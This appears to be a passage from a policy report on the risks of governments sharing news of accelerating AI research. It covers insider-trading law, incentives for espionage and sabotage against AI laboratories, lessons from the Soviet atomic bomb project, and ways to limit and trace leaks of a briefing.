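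The Lowy Institute is sceptical that the prices make good intelligence indicators, because they help only when they show a clear upward or downward trend. A spike might also come from a rich gambler with a hunch. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that foreign services could manipulate these markets as easily as they can read them, and the home government could presumably place misleading bets too. A single price is therefore weak evidence, but it would be more useful to a rival that had already heard a rumour, because a large bet by a new account would be an easily obtained second source.

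### Whether insider-dealing law reaches a foreign official

Suppose an aide to a British minister hears in a briefing that Anthropic has a bigger lead than was publicly known, and buys its shares on the Nasdaq. American courts derived the offence of insider trading from a ban on fraud, so prosecutors normally have to show that someone breached a duty, not just that the trader had better information than other people. Under the misappropriation theory, which the Supreme Court accepted in 1997, it is fraud to trade secretly on information in breach of a duty to its source. The aide owes that duty to the British government, and perhaps also to the US government if the aide signed a promise of confidentiality. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that members of Congress and federal employees owe such a duty, but doesn't mention foreign officials.

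Working abroad wouldn't protect the aide, because the shares trade in the United States. Spagnuolo, the Google engineer, is an Italian citizen who lives in Switzerland, according to Fortune (2026). The authorities arrested him in New York, so they didn't need another country to extradite him.

If the briefing were about OpenAI, which has no listed shares, the aide would have to trade shares in its investors or suppliers. American law may cover those trades too. In 2024 a California jury found a drug-company executive liable for using news of his employer's takeover to buy options in a similar company. His employer's rules barred him from using its confidential information to trade other companies' securities, which helped the regulator's case. An aide whose confidentiality agreement covered only disclosure would have a better defence.

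Bets and commodity contracts come under different rules. Lawyers call the main ones the Eddie Murphy rule, after a star of *Trading Places* (1983), in which the villains try to profit from a stolen crop report. The charges against Van Dyke are the first use of the rule by either of the two American agencies that enforce it, according to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026). One provision applies only to federal employees and agents. Another applies to "any person" who steals or misappropriates federal information and trades on it, as Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) explains, and that wording does not exclude foreigners. But this second provision protects only American government information, so it probably would not cover a British aide who bet on the British government's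 planned response.

In October a federal judge, Margaret Garnett, refused to dismiss the charges against Van Dyke but left for trial the major question of whether his bets were "swaps", a type of contract covered by commodities law. To qualify, the bets must relate to an event with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence, according to Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026). Van Dyke's lawyers argue that a raid on Venezuela is not inherently economic. That argument would be much weaker for a contract on whether Washington will restrict a trillion-dollar company.

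Wire fraud carries the longest sentence, up to 20 years, but the information must count as the government's property. Garnett ruled that plans for a military operation qualify, because most of their value to the government comes from secrecy. An appeals court had earlier ruled that advance news of Medicare payment rates does not qualify, because it was regulatory. A briefing on AI acceleration could include intelligence about a developer's unreleased systems, which resembles the military plans, and a decision to limit the developer's training runs, which looks more like the Medicare rates. That decision might well be the most profitable part to know. The Eddie Murphy rule has no property requirement, so it would fill some of this gap for bets and commodity contracts.

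European law is simpler and stricter. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation of 2014, people may not trade on information that they know, or ought to know, is inside information, even if they haven't broken a promise to anyone. The ban applies anywhere in the world if the security trades on a European market, so it would cover an American or Japanese official who used such information to buy shares in ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for producing advanced chips. The EU's highest court ruled in 2015 that information can be precise enough to count as inside information even if its holder can't tell which way the price will move. An aide who knows that AI progress has doubled, but not whether a developer's shares will rise or fall, could still break the law by trading on it. Britain kept very similar rules when it left the EU.

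The briefing should be legal, since the regulation allows people to pass on inside information in the normal exercise of their duties. It is less clear whether those duties cover a minister's adviser calling a friend at a bank to ask how the news might affect markets.

### State investment funds

A state investment fund can trade on a far larger scale than an aide. If a fund holds $500 billion in shares and sells 1% of them before prices fall 10%, it avoids a loss of $500 million, over a thousand times Van Dyke's alleged profit. The sale could also look like ordinary rebalancing.

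American securities law defines a "person" broadly enough to include a foreign government and its agencies. A state also has limited immunity when it acts as an ordinary investor, because American courts can hear civil cases about a state's commercial activity. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the sovereign immunity statute doesn't protect a state-owned company from criminal charges, although other legal doctrines might.

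It is harder to say whom the fund has defrauded. If the recipient's leaders tell the fund to sell, the fund isn't deceiving its own government. The case would depend on whether the recipient had promised the United States not to use the information, and whether a court would treat breaking a diplomatic promise as fraud. No American court seems to have ruled on this. If the agreement required only secrecy, the fund could argue that selling shares discloses nothing. A government that briefs others could weaken that argument by making them promise not to trade on what they hear or let their funds do so.

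EU law avoids the problem because it doesn't require a breach of duty. It exempts governments when they carry out monetary, exchange-rate or public-debt policy, but the exemption doesn't cover buying shares for profit. A fund would have a defence if the people who decided on the trade had no access to the briefing, and many funds keep their managers separate from ministers. In other states the same few people run the fund and the government, and an outside regulator would struggle to show what they had told one another.

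The recipient might also think that selling shares is a legitimate way to prepare. A finance minister might see protecting the country's pension reserves as no different from protecting its power grid, although the investors who bought the shares from the pension fund would disagree.

### Why prosecutors would rarely get that far

If the allegations are true, Van Dyke made the investigators' work easier by opening a new account, betting on one country, moving the money soon afterwards and then trying to delete the evidence. A more careful trader could buy small amounts of several stocks through a relative or a foreign company. The American regulator would then need bank and broker records from abroad. Foreign regulators usually share these under a standing agreement, but they can refuse on grounds of national interest. They would be most likely to refuse when the suspect is their own government's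 fund.

The United States can punish traders it catches, but it can't stop offshore prediction markets from listing contracts on its secrets. According to Lawfare, the American rule against listing contracts on war, terrorism or assassination binds only exchanges registered in the United States. Van Dyke allegedly used a virtual private network, which can disguise a user's location, to reach Polymarket's offshore exchange.

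A trial would also require the government to prove what the suspect knew. The raid in Van Dyke's case was already famous, but the court still had to discuss pseudonyms and disguises for Special Forces witnesses, and the judge has barred courtroom artists from drawing some of them, Infobae reports. To convict someone who had traded on a briefing, prosecutors would have to show that the briefing took place and roughly what it contained. They would probably have to wait while it remained secret, and they might still want to protect the details once it was public. A record of who was told, and when, would help them, but only if the recipient handed it over.

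Van Dyke's lawyers argue that he couldn't have known his bets were illegal, because nobody had faced such charges before. Garnett replied that there is always a first time. *Judge In Maduro Raid Case Mulls If Other Wagers Relevant* (Brush, 2026) reports that on 1 December she was considering whether he may cite similar bets by other people as evidence that he didn't think he was breaking the law. A foreign official who had never signed an American agreement or received any instructions about trading would have a stronger form of this defence.

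Some recipients of a briefing cannot be prosecuted for trading on it. Serving heads of government and foreign ministers are generally immune from prosecution in other countries, and accredited diplomats are immune from criminal prosecution in the country where they serve. Lower-ranking officials who trade for themselves have no such protection, but their government can decline to extradite them. The United States might not even request extradition, because charging an ally's official would mean accusing that ally in open court, perhaps while both governments were still trying to agree on how to handle the AI system discussed in the briefing.

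## What official confirmation adds to a rival's reasons to spy

A rival's intelligence service has to decide how much effort to put into stealing the technology behind an AI acceleration, and that depends on whether it thinks the acceleration is real. Official confirmation makes the decision easier, even if no government announces it publicly. The service may find it in a newspaper's account of a leaked briefing or in the files of an ally that was briefed, and a rival that receives its own briefing gets it directly.

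Like an investor, a rival's intelligence service would trust a government's word more than a rumour or a company's announcement, although a government might exaggerate to deter the rival or make it waste money. The service's experts can check a technical disclosure themselves because it explains how something works, but official confirmation may contain no technical detail.

### When spying pays

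The argument that confirmation encourages spying has three premises. The first is that spying takes money and skilled people, and does diplomatic damage if discovered. The second is that intelligence services put their effort where they believe there is something valuable to find. The third is that confirmation strengthens that belief. If all three hold and nothing else changes, confirmation leads to more spying.

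Suppose a stolen system would be worth 100 to the rival if the acceleration is real and nothing if it isn't. An operation to steal it costs 8 and has a 20% chance of success. If the rival's intelligence service thinks there is a 30% chance that the acceleration is real, the average gain is 0.3 × 0.2 × 100 = 6, so the operation loses 2 on average. The operation breaks even if the service thinks the chance is 40%, and at 80% the average gain is 16, which is 8 more than the operation costs.

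A service can also choose how much to spend. Suppose its chance of success is 1 − exp(−0.0279c) when it spends c. The chance is 20% at c = 8, as before, and each further unit adds a little less than the last. The table shows the net gain from the original operation and the budget with the highest expected gain. The beliefs of 30%, 46% and 90% come from the earlier example about investors, who first heard a company's claim and then a leaked government briefing.

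| Belief that the acceleration is real | Net gain from spending 8 | Best budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% (before any claim) | −2 | 0 |
| 46% (after the company's claim) | 1.2 | 9 |
| 90% (after the leaked briefing) | 10 | 33 |
| 80% (already convinced) | 8 | 29 |
| 98% (convinced, then confirmation) | 11.6 | 36 |

In this example, the company's claim is enough to make spying worthwhile, but confirmation nearly quadruples the best budget. A service that was already 80% sure would spend about a quarter more after confirmation.

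Spying may also be getting cheaper, which would make confirmation less important. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model for a largely automated cyberattack. If AI halved the cost of the operation to 4, the operation would break even at a belief of 20%, so an intelligence service with a belief of 30% would go ahead without waiting for confirmation.

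Learning which company has the system could help the service more than confirmation that the system exists. If any of five companies might have it and the service picks one at random, its chance of success falls from 20% to 4%. The operation then has an expected loss of 4.8, even if the service is 80% sure that the system exists.

### Attention and silence

A briefing can help a rival even if it contains nothing new. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an "attention hazard" as the risk that comes from drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already known. An adversary has to pick the few projects worth the effort from countless possibilities, and seeing what its opponents worry about helps it choose. Foreign intelligence services read claims about AI every day, alongside claims about drones, quantum computers and new missiles. A service that learned one government had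 urgently warned another about the pace of AI research would know which of these subjects worried the people with the best data.

Trying to hide a subject can also draw attention to it. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

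American agencies therefore sometimes refuse to confirm or deny what most people already believe. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. Newspapers exposed the operation the next year. When a journalist requested records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. American courts have since accepted that official acknowledgement can do harm even after wide press coverage. Acknowledgement removes any remaining doubt, and a foreign government may feel it has to respond to an official statement about something it could have ignored in a newspaper.

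Refusing to comment protects a secret only if officials also refuse when the rumour is false. Suppose they decline to comment on every true rumour but on only one in ten false ones, and deny the rest. A refusal is then ten times as likely when the rumour is true, so it raises a rival intelligence service's estimate that the rumour is true from 30% to 81%, well past the point where spying is worthwhile. Officials find it hard to refuse consistently, as one showed by correcting Senator Warner's remark about Mythos.

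### What Moscow knew before Truman spoke

The atomic bomb is a good test of the argument because Soviet leaders received clues, stolen documents, an official remark and public proof at different times.

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist in military service, noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics. According to The New York Review of Books, he rightly concluded that there was a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet one. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Western physicists had withheld their papers to protect the secret, but the missing papers revealed it to someone who knew what to expect in the journals. Foreign intelligence services, like investors, would notice if AI companies stopped publishing figures on automated research.

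Soviet intelligence already had much better evidence. In September 1941 a spy in London verified that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article on historian David Holloway's book about the Soviet project. The next month Moscow received a British government committee's report, which concluded that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. Holloway says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* that this intelligence had no effect at first. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, thought the information from his British spies was so good that it might be a trap. One intelligence officer later recalled that Beria suspected the enemy of trying to trick the Soviet Union into spending heavily on work with no future.

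Beria's reaction casts doubt on the premise that confirmation strengthens belief. A service that stole a briefing from an ally's ministry might also suspect a trap, and so might a rival that Washington briefed directly. If the service thinks Washington would be half as likely to send the message if it were false as if it were true, confirmation raises its belief from 30% to only 46%, the same as the company's claim did.

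Soviet leaders had assumed that nobody could build an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future, but Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that the spies' reports eventually made the Kremlin take more interest in its own nuclear scientists. In September 1942 Stalin approved a small project to find out whether a bomb was possible. Its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, read the British report that autumn and judged a bomb much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

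Later, Klaus Fuchs supplied a sketch of the American plutonium bomb, with its main dimensions, and explained implosion, which sets off the bomb by compressing the plutonium with ordinary explosives. But the Soviet government didn't give its own project much more money after receiving this better information. Holloway estimates that the whole project employed at most about 1,000 people in early 1945, and in May its leaders asked for only another 400 at Kurchatov's laboratory.

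### Potsdam, Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

On 24 July 1945, after a session of the Potsdam conference, President Truman mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. By his own account, he did not call it atomic. The State Department's *Editor's Note* prints four memoir accounts of the exchange because its historians found no official record. In three of them, Stalin replied only that he hoped the Americans would make good use of the weapon. Stalin's interpreter, whom Holloway cites, remembered only a nod.

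Truman thought Stalin hadn't understood his remark, and boasted of this in a handwritten note. The Department of Energy's *Potsdam Note* points out that Stalin had in fact learned of the project three years before Truman did. Soviet agents had reported that the test would use plutonium and take place on 10 July, six days earlier than it did. The remark would have meant little to someone who knew nothing about the project, but Stalin knew enough to work out what Truman had left unsaid. A government that gives a vague briefing may likewise tell a well-informed rival more than it intends.

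It is hard to show that the remark changed Soviet policy. Three Soviet officials at Potsdam wrote in their memoirs that Stalin spoke of speeding up the project. Holloway points out, however, that the Soviet Union kept to its date of 10 August for attacking Japan, even though Stalin would lose promised territory if the war ended first. After the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, Stalin brought the attack forward by 48 hours. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* also places the decision to make the bomb a high-priority industrial project after Hiroshima. On 20 August Stalin set up a special committee to run it, and later told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. By 1951 over 600,000 people were involved, about half of them finding and mining uranium.

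Truman's remark came only 13 days before Hiroshima, so it may not have had time to take effect. The American strategist Brodie argues in *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons* that Hiroshima revealed the most important secret about the bomb, that it existed, and must have impressed even the Russians, who already knew. Hiroshima did this by destroying a city, and the end of the war soon freed people and money for the Soviet project, so a government's statement about AI research would have a much smaller effect.

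On 12 August, according to the Nuclear Museum, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. The report was a technical disclosure as well as a confirmation. It described the basic physics, named the main sites and explained roughly which methods of producing bomb material had worked. This helped other countries avoid dead ends. The report left out implosion, but Fuchs had already described that.

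The first American edition of the report contained a sentence about an unexpected effect that had almost stopped the Hanford reactors from working, and the next edition omitted it. When the American physicist Arnold Kramish reviewed the Russian translation in 1948, he found the sentence in it. The translators had worked mainly from the later edition, so they must have compared the two and noticed the sentence that the Americans had marked as important by removing it.

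Spies gave the Soviet Union much of its technical knowledge about the atomic bomb and told its leaders that one was possible. After Hiroshima, those leaders gave the project priority, along with the money and labour it had lacked. Carnegie Quarterly reports that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying. It tested one in August 1949, so by those estimates espionage saved two or three years.

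There is less evidence that confirmation led to more spying. According to *Soviet Nuclear Espionage in the USA during World War II*, Truman's decision to use the bomb compelled Moscow to strengthen its intelligence work on the weapon. But Fuchs had already handed over his most important material by then. In the autumn of 1945, Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk in Canada, and Elizabeth Bentley, an American courier, exposed Soviet spy networks, so Moscow had to suspend much of its spying in North America when it had the most reason to expand it.

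Holloway doubts that an earlier and franker statement to Stalin would have stopped the Soviet bomb, because it was the American monopoly that worried Stalin. But he thinks Truman should have told Stalin that each country knew of the other's project and that they needed to discuss the future. That might have done less damage to relations, though Stalin could also have taken it as a threat. If Washington briefed Beijing on AI acceleration, confirming what Chinese spies already knew would give away little. But it would be hard to find out what they knew, and Truman badly misjudged what Stalin knew.

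### What spies would look for in an AI laboratory

Fuchs gave the Soviets a bomb design and also told them how few atomic weapons the United States had after the war, nine in 1946 and 13 in 1947. That was far too few to seriously threaten a country the size of the Soviet Union. A spy in an AI laboratory would similarly want to know about plans and quantities, such as when the next system will be ready and how many copies of it the company can afford to run.

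Model weights are the most obvious target. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that companies' unreleased models are more valuable targets than their public ones, especially models that automate AI research. A rival with enough chips could use a stolen research model to help build its next system. It could also transfer the model's abilities to smaller, cheaper models, a process called distillation, and so get around some of the limits that American export controls place on its chip supply.

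Stolen weights go out of date faster when AI progress accelerates. If the pace doubles, a model that would have kept a rival level with the leader for eight months does so for only four. Research methods may stay useful for longer, because a rival can use them to build later models.

The public evidence of theft is patchy. Hackers got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and exposed details of its designs, according to The Cipher Brief. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with Claude and training their own models on the answers. That accusation came from a competitor and concerned distillation from a model that customers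 can use, which would not help anyone reach an unreleased system. None of these incidents involved the weights of a leading unreleased model, but a successful theft of those might never become public.

AI companies probably could not keep out a determined state. The Cipher Brief cites experts who think commercial security products alone cannot currently protect an internet-connected system from a state. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says one undisclosed flaw in commonly used software would be enough to spy on projects at most AI companies. When Anthropic introduced stricter security in May 2025, it did not claim it could stop the most capable state attackers. Outsiders have little evidence about the stronger protection it was due to have by its acceleration threshold.

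The Cipher Brief also reports that Chinese cyber activity rose by 150% in 2024, according to the security firm CrowdStrike. That figure is weak evidence about AI laboratories in particular, because it covers every industry and CrowdStrike sells protection against such activity. Still, it suggests that many Chinese operations began without any official confirmation.

### The incentive to sabotage

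A rival that can't steal the technology might try to disable it. Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that rivals have reason to do this whether or not the country building the AI can control it. A country that built AI far more capable than people would endanger every other country if it lost control of it, and would have the power to dominate its rivals if it didn't. The three therefore expect rivals to interfere before a project gets that far, covertly at first, then with open cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

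Spying comes first in this sequence because saboteurs need to know what to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state can expect to lose its project as soon as any rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. If the stakes are high enough, a fairly weak belief would justify sabotage. Suppose a rival expects 1,000 units of harm from an American lead if the acceleration is real, has a 50% chance of preventing that harm by sabotage, and expects 100 units of harm from retaliation. Sabotage then breaks even if the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the acceleration is real, half the probability needed for theft in the earlier example.

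Hendrycks and colleagues are mainly worried about fully autonomous AI research, which they distinguish from the AI-assisted research that METR mostly found at Anthropic. A rival could easily hear from an inaccurate leak that AI was building itself, when the briefing had only reported that researchers were working twice as fast.

The incentive may still not lead to an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A rival that is successfully copying an American company's research also has a good reason not to sabotage the project, because the company would search for intruders and change its systems, and the rival could lose its access.

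Confirmation could even make sabotage less likely if the rival had feared something worse. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to accept inspections, so that rivals can distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary commercial AI. Washington might reassure Beijing a little by showing that people still direct the research and can stop it. Its word alone probably wouldn't be enough, because Beijing could suspect disinformation, as Beria did with his spies' reports.

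### What rivals can't learn from public sources

One objection is that China doesn't need a leak. Its companies can read everything American laboratories publish. The Cipher Brief estimated, apparently in early 2025, that they were seven to ten months behind. In June 2026 Axios reported that one leaderboard placed a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about a fifth of the running cost. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, told Axios that China may well have very good models that it keeps private. If so, Chinese researchers may be seeing the same acceleration in their own work.

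The objection holds for the bare fact of acceleration, but not for its exact scale, its cause or what the US government privately believes about it. The scale matters a great deal to a country trying to catch up. Suppose a Chinese developer is eight months behind and continues at the old pace, while the American leader speeds up by a factor somewhere in METR's range of 1.3 to 3. After a year, the gap will have grown to between about 12 and 32 months of progress at the old pace. The Chinese developer might close a 12-month gap with its own research, but a 32-month gap would give its government a much stronger reason to steal.

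Waiting to copy the leader's results also becomes less attractive. Brodie writes that Admiral Tirpitz kept Germany out of submarines until 1905, partly because he preferred to let richer countries pay for the experiments. Germany could then buy a model as good as any other navy's. AI companies, however, keep their best research systems for themselves, and a follower who waits while the leader accelerates falls further behind. Bostrom suggests that secrets may leak faster as the technological gap widens. If that is true of AI, part of the leader's extra progress would reach its rivals anyway.

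A rival can get these details from a briefed ally instead of from the company or Washington, and the ally's ministries may be easier to penetrate than an American intelligence agency. The Soviet Union got its first firm news of the atomic bomb from London, and Fuchs reached Los Alamos as a member of the British team. The earlier estimates of penetration treated the risk in each capital as fixed, but a briefing gives hostile services a new reason to try. If the chance for each of five governments rises from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least one is penetrated rises from 23% to 41%.

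## How governments limit who knows, and what the limits cost

A government that briefs its allies can still reduce the risk by telling fewer people, giving them less detail, restricting whom they can tell, waiting until shortly before publication, or making leaks easier to trace. Compartmentation combines two of these methods by restricting a secret to named people and telling each person only the part they need. Governments developed most of these methods to control their own staff, and several work abroad only if the other government cooperates.

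### Telling fewer people

The planners of the D-Day landings kept a list of everyone allowed to know where and when the Allies would invade France. They called it the bigot list, after the code word on the plans. Even senior officers couldn't see the plans unless they were on the list. The list helped in April 1944, when German torpedo boats attacked a rehearsal off the English coast and ten officers who knew the plans went missing. The commanders knew whom to look for, and kept searching until they had recovered all ten bodies, which confirmed that the Germans had captured none of them.

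People on an access list can still leak what they know. The same month, an American general, Henry Miller, told guests at a London dinner that the invasion would come before 15 June. Eisenhower demoted him and sent him home, but Washington couldn't have done the same to a British minister who leaked.

The United States still uses named lists for special access programmes. Only a few senior officials, such as the defence secretary, can create one, and they must first conclude that ordinary classification doesn't protect the secret well enough. In the most sensitive cases, the Pentagon denies that the programme exists and tells only a handful of senior members of Congress. The F-117 stealth aircraft flew for seven years before the air force acknowledged it in 1988. By then a toy company was selling a model kit of a secret stealth fighter, but the kit's shape was wrong. The programme had protected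 the design much better than the aircraft's existence, and a programme for AI acceleration would probably do the same.

The strictest limit is to tell only the leaders. In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret agreement in Quebec to share atomic research. Congress didn't know about the agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended most of that cooperation. The act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, later told Churchill that he wouldn't have cut Britain off if he had known. American officials also couldn't find their copy of a 1944 atomic agreement because someone had misfiled it among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide.

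A promise that only two leaders know about can disappear when one of them dies or leaves office. Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July 2026. If US officials had briefed only his predecessor in June, the British government might have had to learn everything again a month later.

### Giving them less

Intelligence agencies often write a report in two versions, with a "tear line" between them. The full version describes the sources, and the shorter one gives the main findings in a form the agency can send to more readers, including foreign ones. A short version about AI acceleration might report that research at one American company was moving roughly twice as fast as before, but leave out the company's name, the test data and the cause.

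A government that receives only a short version of a briefing has to take more on trust. Around 2000, German intelligence began passing the United States reports from an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Germans wouldn't let American officers interview him. The US government used his claims, which turned out to be false, to argue for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some American officials had doubts, but they were in a weak position to argue their case without having met him. Similarly, an ally told only that AI progress had doubled couldn't know whether the figure came from a solid measurement or from one that changes a lot with the choice of tests.

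An oral briefing leaves no document for a spy to copy or a newspaper to print. But people remember conversations differently, as the four memoir accounts of Truman's remark to Stalin show. Most officials would also write their own notes afterwards, which the home government could not correct or protect.

Supervised reading rooms let people study a document without keeping it. In early 2016, during trade talks between the European Union and the United States, German members of parliament could read negotiating texts in a guarded room at the economics ministry, without their phones. Greenpeace published 248 pages of the texts that May. Many officials had access elsewhere, so the leak may not have come from the reading room.

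A reading room would add little protection to a two-page briefing, since a reader could memorise it. The room would be more useful for evidence such as METR's full assessment of Anthropic. A British expert could spend two days with the assessment at the American embassy in London, then tell the prime minister whether its conclusion was sound. Britain would get an independent check without the data entering its files.

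### Stopping them from passing it on

Under originator control, a recipient may not pass information on without the supplier's consent. American agencies mark the documents this rule covers, and allied intelligence services generally follow a version of it. The rule is the main defence against information spreading to advisers and other ministries.

The Quebec agreement contained such a rule. Neither Britain nor the United States could tell third parties about the atomic work without the other's consent. In late 1944 the British let the physicist Hans von Halban visit Paris, where he discussed the work with the French scientist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was furious. But Britain had made commitments to French scientists in 1940, before the Americans were involved, and British officials felt they had to honour them. An ally briefed on AI could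 also have earlier commitments that lead it to share information despite such a rule.

Courts can also override originator control. In 2010 the Court of Appeal in London ordered the government to publish seven paragraphs summarising what American officials had told British intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had detained. Ministers objected that publication would break originator control, but the judges took into account that an American court had already made similar findings public. Britain has since made it harder for courts to order such disclosures, but other allies may not have done so.

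Originator control also takes time. If an ally needs consent for each new group of readers, and each request takes three days, five requests in a row take up half the time that a 30-day secret lasts. The home government could avoid much of this delay by approving certain posts in advance, such as the finance minister and two specialists at a technical institute.

### Telling them hours before the public

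On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. He kept the news within a small group while they chose a response, and told his main allies only after he had decided on a naval blockade. A message reached the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, late on 21 October. The next day, American envoys showed photographs of the sites to the leaders of Britain, France, West Germany and Canada. Kennedy announced the discovery on television at 7 p.m. Washington time that evening.

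Such short notice leaves little time for a leak. Even if 200 people hear the news and each leaks at a rate of 0.5 leaks a year, the higher rate assumed earlier for fresh news, the chance of a leak within six hours is about 7%. Kennedy's secret nearly came out in Washington instead. By 21 October the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had worked out much of the story, and he had to ask their publishers to hold it back.

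In Paris, President de Gaulle asked the American envoy, Dean Acheson, whether he had come to consult him or to inform him. Acheson admitted he had come to inform him, and de Gaulle supported Kennedy anyway. Canada's prime minister, John Diefenbaker, had less than two hours' notice. In parliament that evening, he suggested that neutral countries inspect the sites, which sounded as though he doubted the American evidence. His government also took about two days to put its air defences, which the two countries ran jointly, on the higher alert Washington wanted. The defence minister had quietly begun preparing the forces without waiting for approval.

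Leaders could judge the photographs within minutes, and Kennedy mainly wanted their political support. Nobody can check a claim about AI acceleration that quickly, and an ally that wants to strengthen its cyber defences needs weeks. A few hours' notice would do little more than let a prime minister prepare a statement and avoid the embarrassment of learning the news from television.

### Making leaks easier to trace

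A sender can give each recipient a slightly different text, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. Two wordings at each of eight points give 2⁸ = 256 versions, enough for 200 people. If a newspaper quotes a passage containing three of these points, the sender can narrow the suspects to about 25, but if the newspaper only paraphrases the text, all 200 remain suspects.

Two recipients who compare their copies can find the differences and remove them. Greenpeace said it had retyped the trade documents because the originals had features that could identify individual copies. The differences should never affect the substance. If Washington told London that progress was 1.9 times as fast and told Ottawa that it was 2.1 times as fast, the allies might notice and stop trusting either figure.

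Records of who opened or printed a document can help identify a leaker even when every copy has the same text. In 2017 a news site asked American officials about a leaked NSA report. The agency found that six people had printed the report and that one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the site. The FBI arrested her within days, but the site still published the story. A government that briefs an ally would depend on the ally to share its records. Neither marked copies nor access records would do much against espionage, because a foreign intelligence service that copies a briefing has no reason to publish it.

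### Borrowing from financial regulation

Financial regulators also have ways to control secrets that many people need to know. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a company whose shares trade in Europe must list the people working for it who have access to inside information. The list normally records why each person has access and when they got it. Everyone listed must acknowledge in writing that they understand the law. The regulator can ask for the list at any time.

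Governments have no duty to list who knows what was said in a briefing, but they could keep such a list. It wouldn't stop anyone from trading on the information, but it would give prosecutors a record of who knew and when. It would also show a foreign intelligence service whom to target, so the ally would have to protect it as carefully as the briefing.

Under the regulation's rules on "market soundings", people must agree to receive inside information before they hear it. For example, a company that plans to sell a large block of shares may want to ask a few investors whether they would buy. Its banker first asks each investor for this agreement, without saying enough to give the information away. Investors who agree may not trade on the information or pass it on. The banker keeps a record and tells them when it is no longer inside information.

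An American official could likewise ask a foreign finance minister to accept conditions before hearing the news. The minister couldn't later claim that nobody had explained the rules, and a promise not to trade would close some of the gaps in American insider-dealing law. But in late 2026, a finance minister who was asked to accept trading restrictions before a conversation about technology could probably guess the subject. It is also unclear when the restrictions would end if the governments never published the news.

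A trading ban is simpler because nobody has to prove what the trader knew. Since 2022 the Federal Reserve has barred its senior officials from buying individual shares and required them to give 45 days' notice before trading most permitted investments. A ban for people briefed on AI would have to be broad, because a ban on one company's shares would reveal which company the secret concerned. It should also cover options and prediction markets. Officials could still tip off a friend, so a ban would mainly stop them from trading in their own names.

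### What a foreign government would accept

The home government can decide on its own how much to say, when to say it and whether to mark the copies. It needs the recipient's help to enforce any limits after the briefing, including reader lists, originator control and trading bans.

Close allies already accept many of these limits for shared intelligence. A Five Eyes government would probably agree to name the officials who receive a briefing and to ask before telling anyone else. It would be more reluctant to send Washington a list of its ministers' political advisers or to let another country regulate its ministers' investments. It might agree instead to keep its own list, apply its own trading ban, and hand over the relevant entries if a suspicious trade occurs. American officials who knew the secret would have to accept the same ban, or the ally could reasonably object that only its own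 people were under suspicion.

A leaders-only briefing would be awkward in a parliamentary system, where a prime minister needs colleagues' support to spend money or change the law. Burnham has set up and will chair a cabinet committee on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. British preparations would presumably have to go through that committee, so several ministers and their staff would soon want to know why the prime minister was suddenly acting with such urgency.

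Burnham may also not want to keep an American briefing secret. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to him about the growing risks on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day at his request. In it, the institute concluded, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham also wants an international agreement that governments and the public should hear about such risks. He would find it hard to argue for that while withholding an American briefing from parliament.

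A rival would accept far fewer limits. Beijing wouldn't tell Washington who had read the briefing, and Washington couldn't check whether Chinese officials or state funds were obeying a trading ban. Washington would have to assume that China would use whatever it heard. China might still keep the news from the public, for example to avoid alarm about how far behind its companies were.

### Sorting the five layers

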